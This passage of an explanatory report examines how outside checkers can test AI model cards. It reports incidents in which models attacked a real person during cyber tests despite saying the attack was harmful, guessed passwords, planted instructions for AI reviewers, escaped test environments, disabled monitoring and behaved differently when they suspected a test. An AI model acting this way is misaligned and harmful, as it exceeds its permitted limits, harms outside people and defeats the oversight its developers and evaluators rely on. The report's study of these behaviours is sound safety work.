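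The June card also reported attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output, and a long run contains a great many of them, so this figure is compatible with misconduct in a fifth of the runs on a very hard task.

### What the October investigations found

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation. Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so UK AISI wanted to know whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise.

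Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

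After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 what it would be right to do would have got the correct answer without learning that it would still attack.

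Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, showed this gap between answers and behaviour. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared.

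That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was real and arguments for that conclusion were therefore more likely to be valid. Two other findings support UK AISI's view more strongly. Less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this.

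To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers used Petri to build 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
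| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 is the clear outlier, but the other results are also informative. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered an attack wrong or outside the task. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into difficulties, so it might attack if those were smaller. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

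GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought that nobody could be hurt. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation. A model can be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was when it called a real person simulated.

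Anthropic reviewed the nine Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight less serious runs, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the test. In five, it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. Anthropic rated the worst run about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the test ran without the cyber safeguards used on generally released models such as Fable 5.

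Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI would not attribute the improvement to training because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose of the scenario 45% of the time.

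Anthropic could investigate this further by suppressing Opus 5.5's internal signs of test awareness and running it on UK AISI's scenarios. It did the same to Mythos 5 for the June card and found no dramatic change in behaviour. If Opus 5.5's attack rate stayed near zero, the case that better training explains the low rate would be much stronger. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

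## Deciding what a mismatch means and what follows from it

A test result can disagree with a model card even when the card is correct. Accusing a developer of making a false statement is serious, so a checker should rule out ordinary explanations first.

### Six questions in order

| Question | Example | What the checker should report |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same model version? | Meta's Llama 4 score came from a chat version that people couldn't download | The score belongs to another version |
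| Is it the same test setup? | The newest Claude models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in about 2% when the system prompt set out the limits | The two figures measure different things |
| Is the gap more than chance? | 25 cases in 500 scenarios, against a published rate of 3.1% | Inconclusive until someone runs more scenarios |
| Does another published document cover it? | OpenAI's safety framework and its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, described below | An explanation, or a conflict between the documents |
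| Is the statement out of date? | METR's September contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card | Accurate when METR wrote it, since superseded |
| Is the statement false or misleading? | Anthropic's Mythos Preview card contained a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6 | A false statement, and whether the developer has corrected it |

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the 30% and 3% figures come from different tests, there is no use calculating whether they differ by chance.

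An ordinary explanation doesn't always clear the developer. In the Llama 4 case, a checker could report that the score was accurate for the version Meta entered, but that the announcement misled readers about the version they could download. An outdated statement can also mislead people who read the card months later, so the checker should say what has replaced it.

A statement is false if it gets a fact wrong. It is misleading if the words are accurate but a reasonable reader would draw a wrong conclusion from them. Neither requires an intention to deceive. The misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview card, for example, was probably just a mistake. A checker who has only test results should report the error without speculating about the motive.

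### When a second document explains the first

TAPVerifier dismissed an alert if an app's privacy policy covered the data. A model card checker should also look for a second document, but that document may itself be in dispute.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework for managing severe risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

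OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI, the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's own experts agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find the framework's wording ambiguous.

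The system card resolves the mismatch only if it clarified the framework rather than changing it. A checker could read the framework as it stood the day before the release and look for the condition about autonomy. If a careful reader couldn't have found it, OpenAI narrowed an earlier promise, and the checker should report a conflict between the two documents.

### What the checker should publish

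Readers have to decide whether to trust the checker as well as the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to describe an evaluation. An audit card covers six features, and the evaluators also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The table applies the format, with invented entries, to the imagined retest of Mythos 5.2 that found 25 cases in 500 scenarios.

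| Feature | What the group might write |
|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Three security researchers who have published two earlier sandbox studies |
| What they evaluated | Mythos 5.2, November 20 to 27; how often it uses things outside its sandbox, not whether it can; results expire when Anthropic changes the model or its safeguards |
| How they evaluated it | 500 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, one run each; the definition of a case; the number of lost runs |
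| Access and resources | A vetted customer's access, with product safeguards on; no internal logs; three weeks and $4,000 |
| Integrity | $1,000 of free credits from Anthropic; no other payment and no confidentiality agreement |
| Review and communication | An outside statistician read the draft; an address for corrections |

An audit card describes an evaluation in general, so someone checking a claim should add the exact sentence from the model card, the date of the version they read, the threshold and tolerance they chose beforehand, and their answers to the six questions. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the checker tested what the developer wrote.

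Few evaluators had been this open. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Three included details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired as a human baseline. Seven described the evaluators' access and resources. Five included a way for readers to submit corrections, and none specified what would make the results out of date.

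These counts measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluations. A report that said it had no outside review, and explained why, could earn full marks for that item. The sample is also old, but a missing expiry condition matters more now that Anthropic can replace Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in ten weeks.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that full reporting is a burden for small groups and that outsiders can't easily verify what evaluators disclose. A group short of time should probably prioritise reporting the model version, the type of access and any funding from the developer, because these are most likely to change how a reader interprets the result.

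### Asking the developer before publication

The developer can often answer questions that an outsider can't. Only Anthropic knows which scenarios produced its 3.1%, and its logs might show that a safeguard interrupted some of the retest's runs. A checker who publishes before asking the developer may have to withdraw the finding.

The checker also has to present the developer's answer fairly. Fortune included OpenAI's denial in its story about GPT-5.3-Codex, but revised the story the same day. It moved the denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and explained the intended purpose of the statement in OpenAI's system card.

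A developer who is asked first might quietly edit the card, delay its answer or press for softer wording. A checker can guard against these risks by saving a dated copy of the card, setting a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and publishing the reply in full while keeping control of the report. If the developer corrects the card in the meantime, the check has done some good, but the report should still give the original wording. If the mismatch reveals a security flaw that attackers could use, the checker should hold back the technical details until the developer has had time to fix it.

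### Who has power over a model card

The WHYPER paper notes that a false description could get an app removed from the store or its maker prosecuted. The leading AI developers, however, sell closed models through their own websites and APIs rather than only through a store. A site that hosts open models could remove one with a false card, and a cloud company could stop reselling a closed model. A leaderboard can change its rules, as LMArena did after the Llama 4 dispute. But none of these companies can compel a developer to hand over its records, as governments sometimes can.

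| Law | Statements it covers | What has to be wrong | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Missing or inadequate documentation, or incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers' statements about following their own safety frameworks | Materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | California's attorney general |
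| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Companies' claims about their products | False, misleading or unsupported when the company made the claim | Federal Trade Commission |

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including their testing methods and results. They must give it to regulators on request, and must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Open models are exempt from these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

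The Act doesn't require developers to publish a model card. The main document they must publish is a summary of the training content. A false sentence in a public card therefore matters to the Commission mainly as a clue that the official documentation may be wrong too.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It includes a standard form for model documentation, and companies that sign the code commit to controlling the quality of what they record. For models with systemic risk, they also send the Commission a report on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

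Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself with access that ordinary customers don't have. It could then settle some disputes about versions and test setups that an outside checker can't resolve.

Staufer and colleagues compared AI regulations from six jurisdictions and found that only the EU's called for evaluators to disclose all the elements of an audit card. They based this finding on the AI Act together with a draft of the code.

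### What California's SB 53 forbids

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more directly to public cards. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card or model card that contains this information counts as the report.

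The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

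Most sentences in a card fall outside this prohibition because they are not about catastrophic risk. Examples are Anthropic's reported score of 55.8% on Terminal-Bench and its statement that the model rarely refuses harmless requests. Its rating of catastrophic alignment risk as "low", however, is clearly a statement about catastrophic risk.

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also limits what a retest can prove. If a developer tests a model carefully, finds no dangerous behaviour and reports this, and an outsider later finds some, the card was wrong but the developer probably didn't break the law. Internal documents from the time would make a violation easier to show. The law therefore helps most by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general.

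Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex materially changed the company's framework, OpenAI had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the requirements a low floor because each company chooses its own safety plan. In February, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

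In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

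New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. It says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. In September 2026, California adopted laws that the governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

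### Two advertised error rates

The closest legal precedent for checking a model card's score involves a much simpler product, Workado's tool for detecting text written by AI. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI text.

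The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% might therefore have been accurate for academic text. Normally, a checker who tested other kinds of text would have to report that the test setup was different. But Workado's advertisement covered all types of text, so the difference was no defence. Chance does not explain the mismatch either, because even a test of 100 texts would have a margin of error of only about 10 points.

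Workado settled, so no court decided whether its claim was false. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to August 28, 2025. According to the FTC, the order allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

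This requirement for evidence could matter more for model cards than the 98% figure itself. An outside checker has to show that a claim is wrong, but the FTC can act if the company had no adequate basis for making it. The FTC can therefore challenge even a claim that outsiders can't test, such as a misbehaviour rate from internal logs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for adequate evidence are still developing but will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

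An earlier Texas case involved an advertised error rate that customers could hardly have checked. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. It agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

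A hospital would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to confirm that rate with 95% confidence (by the rule of three). If the real rate were ten times higher, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have a 90% chance of finding no severe errors. Publishing the definition and method would let a hospital see what Pieces had counted as severe, though it wouldn't prove the figure.

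### The inquiries and lawsuits of 2026

The 2026 actions against the largest developers have produced allegations but no findings that their published claims were false. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in early October that an FTC probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

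Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve it.

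California's suit of November 16 is closer to a dispute about a system card, because it compares what OpenAI said about its testing with what allegedly happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had already escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

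If the case goes to trial, the court may see evidence that no outside checker could get. The claim about oversight describes a process, so logs, alerts and staff messages could confirm or refute it. California had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. OpenAI says it is being singled out in the suit for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published detailed technical and independent reports.

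Attorney General Rob Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, or to write sentences too vague to be false. SB 53 limits this for large developers by requiring them to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but they can still say little about most other behaviour.

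## Where the comparison between apps and models fails

An Android app without the READ_CONTACTS permission can't read the address book through the system's contacts functions, whatever its code contains. AI models have no comparable guarantee. Analysts also can't search a model's weights the way they search an app's bytecode, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, because apps have milder versions of the same problems or a checker can find the missing evidence elsewhere.

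### A permission limits even code that has never run

Suppose a poker game contains hidden code that will copy the address book on January 1, 2030. No ordinary test before that date will trigger it. But if the game's manifest doesn't request READ_CONTACTS, the copying will fail. A checker can read that short file and rule out behaviour that nobody has ever observed.

The limit applies only to access that requires the permission. The game could still prompt the player to pick a friend from the address book, or find names in a file that another app saved in shared storage. An update could also request the permission, though the new manifest would list it.

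Someone checking a model mostly has to rely on test runs. If 10,000 runs contain no failures, the true failure rate on similar inputs could still be about 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at ten million conversations a day. The estimate also doesn't cover different kinds of input. Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of six words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ such sequences, and trying a million of them every second would take about 30 billion years. Most real triggers are less arbitrary, so testers who try likely inputs do find some, but they can't show that none remain. UK AISI cautions that its tests for sabotage of safety research, which it has also run on Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, cover only a limited number of scenarios.

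Training a model on a behaviour specification makes forbidden conduct less likely, but unlike a permission check, it can't stop the model when it starts to lie. Safeguards outside the model work more like a permission check, because they can block an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. But the classifiers that do the blocking are also statistical models. Anthropic expects those on Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests, and they can presumably let some harmful ones through too.

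### What an agent can reach

An agent does have enforced limits. The company that deploys it decides which tools the model can call, which passwords and access keys it holds, and which network addresses it can contact. Software outside the model enforces those decisions, so a checker can test them without prompting the model.

Suppose a company states that its office assistant can read staff calendars but can't change them or send email. A checker can use the assistant's access key to try to create an appointment and send a message. If the server rejects both requests because the key lacks the necessary rights, it will also reject them when they come from the model, however cleverly someone words the prompt. The checker learns more from a few direct attempts than from thousands of conversations, because the server applies a fixed rule.

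The checker has to test the actual system, because its operators may be wrong about its limits. Anthropic learned this from the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anyone who relied on the instructions would have recorded a limit that didn't exist. Trying to open a public web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the error.

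UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its testing: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. The internet controls are the most like app permissions, because they can block a connection even when the model's reasoning treats the target as allowed.

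Access limits have the same weakness as Android permissions, because neither specifies what the access is for. An agent with a command line and an open internet connection has something like every permission, so a list of its tools rules out very little. Permissions can also allow more in combination than each one suggests. For example, an agent allowed to read email and open any web page can send an email's contents to a stranger by putting them in the address of the page it requests.

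A chatbot can cause some harms without tools, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. Limits on tool access also depend on the deployment, so the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't state them in a model card. The company that connects the model to its calendars and email can state them, so a checker should look for them in that company's documents.

### Weights can't be searched like code

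In an app's bytecode, a call to the function that returns the phone number is a visible instruction. A program can list such calls in seconds, although scrambled code may hide some of them. A model's weights are a huge collection of numbers, and a single reply is computed from a great many of them. They contain no instruction for deleting a file or flattering a user.

By 2026, interpretability researchers could read some of a model's internal states during a run and strengthen or suppress some of them. These methods give a checker useful evidence, though of a different kind from a list of calls.

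Anthropic used these methods to study how often Claude Mythos 5.2 acted on a suspicion that it was being tested. In the procedure cheema describes, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant the internal readouts contained no sign of test awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts linked the awareness to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

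Someone who read only the transcripts could have missed many of these cases. In its June system card, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". The readouts also indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that it was breaking the rules when it took reckless actions. Such evidence could help separate misconduct from misunderstanding, which is hard to do from actions alone.

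The 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic's card for offering little or no estimate of either. The figure also depends on a judge's reading of the internal evidence, and it covers only conversations that took place in the audit. In this respect, the method is more like attaching a debugger to a running program than searching its code. It can show what was happening in a run that somebody chose to examine, but it can't list everything the model might do.

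Few outsiders can repeat tests that examine a closed model's internals, because the developer controls access to them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model's written output may not show that it has identified a likely test. Anyone with enough hardware can apply similar methods to a model with public weights.

### A rate in place of a yes or no

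CHABADA described each app with a row of ones and zeros, because the code either contained a given call or didn't. For a model, most of the entries would be rates. Each would need a confidence interval and apply only to one combination of instructions, tools and sampling settings.

The system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when it ran with claude.ai's safety instructions. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state something false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A business that writes its own system prompt may therefore get noticeably different behaviour from the same weights, and a rate measured under either prompt would not describe the model in general.

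Apps also vary. The same app may show different screens in different countries, or send more data after a message from its developer's server. But the calls in the package stay the same until someone changes the code, so an analyst has something fixed to describe. Someone checking a model can partly make up for lacking this by testing it under several ordinary system prompts and publishing all the results. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests under two prompts and 15% under a third, "rarely refuses" is a fair description only under the first two.

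### Products that change after the card appears

The safeguards on a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would hand some requests to Opus 4.8, that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it planned to adjust them after release. The September card compares Fable 5.1's false positives with those of Fable 5 "at launch", so the safeguards may have changed in between. If one person measured Fable 5's refusals in June and another in August, their results could differ even if neither made a mistake.

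Apps, like models, change often, and a developer can switch on a feature from a server without issuing an update. But each version of an app is a numbered file that a researcher can keep and examine again years later. The same is true of public model weights. With a hosted model, an outsider can keep the transcripts and the version name, but not the system that produced them.

Rerunning the same kind of test every month would at least reveal large changes. Suppose a safeguard blocks 5% of harmless requests, and an adjustment raises that to 10%. A checker who compared 200 requests before the change with 200 afterwards would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. With 500 in each group, the chance rises to about 85%. Monthly tests would usually miss small adjustments, so the date of the test belongs in the report even when the version name hasn't changed.

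### Too few models to define normal

CHABADA learned what was normal from 22,521 apps. There are far fewer frontier models, and counting their names overstates the number. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Models with different weights aren't fully independent either, because developers draw on many of the same public web pages and use similar training methods. Anthropic also trained Fable 5.1 partly on text that other models had written. The correction used earlier for scenarios that share a sandbox gives a rough idea of the effect. If the results of five models from one developer have a correlation of 0.8, the five models provide as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. UK AISI's comparison of simulated attacks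 covered eight models from only two developers.

There are enough agent tools and skills to apply CHABADA's method. Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools, and Wu and colleagues examined 49,943 skills. Most have a description and some code, so a researcher could group them by topic and look for unusual calls almost exactly as CHABADA does.

For models, a reviewer could compare runs instead. One model can do the same kind of office task thousands of times, and the reviewer could start with the runs in which its tool calls differed most from the rest. This would help find rare misconduct, but it would miss anything the model does every time, just as CHABADA missed spying that was common in a whole cluster of apps.

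### Mythos 5.2 and the suspected test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or says that it is probably being tested. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding accompanied UK AISI's wider review, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the review, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

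Mythos 5.2 can consider that it might be in an evaluation without concluding that it is, and neither thought shows that it changed its behaviour. The 96% also comes from a single test, so it doesn't mean that the model considers this possibility in 96% of all its work.

Figures for earlier models are mostly lower, but they don't form a reliable trend because testers counted different things. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is lower than the 96% partly because it counts only cases with a link to a choice. It also comes from a different set of conversations.

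A model's statements about whether it is being tested can be misleading. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

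Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn reports that removing thoughts about evaluation from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, while adding such thoughts reduced it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that thought they were in an alignment test generally didn't attack. This may partly explain Opus 5.5's good results.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.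 Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from Terminal-Bench, an ordinary benchmark, so its good results on obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, comparing decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

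This could explain much of the conflict. peralice's added line mentioned a benchmark for agent behaviour, which may have hinted at the objective. A model may hold back if it interprets theரtest as a check on its conduct, but attack more readily if it interprets the test as a hacking contest with invented targets, as GPT-6 Astra perhaps did in UK AISI's simulations. A misbehaviour rate in a system card could therefore be too low or too high, depending on how the model interpreted the test's purpose.

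Other evidence is weaker or points to no effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the findings mixed and cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted thoughts about testing into the reasoning of models with public weights and found little effect on their benchmark behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which extra training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned a test. Removing the runs in which a model mentions being tested therefore won't necessarily leave only natural behaviour.

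A checker who doesn't know the direction of the effect can still see how much evidence is missing. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 500 runs of an alignment test, but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. Taken together, the runs give 95% confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below 0.6%. But the model suspects nothing in only 20 runs, and with no failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper limit is 14%. If ordinary work seldom makes the model suspicious, the 14% limit is more relevant.

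However, a model may sometimes suspect that it is in a simulation during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models have mentioned being in one even in deployment. That would make tests and real use more alike, but a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones may treat them carelessly.

### Testing with real conversations

One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to build it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, starts with recent conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The new model then continues each conversation from a point in the middle. Because the prompts come from real users, their mix reflects what people ask.

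Outsiders can use public conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The researchers compared the results with their best estimates of the rates in real use. They caution that people's use of AI has changed, so older conversations may not reveal the same failures or the same rates. A single new reply also can't show what an agent would do over several hours with live tools.

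Developers can also suppress the internal signs of test awareness, but Anthropic's reassuring result for Mythos 5 may not hold for Mythos 5.2, which shows more test awareness. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but usually only the developer or its customers can do it, and it finds problems after they occur.

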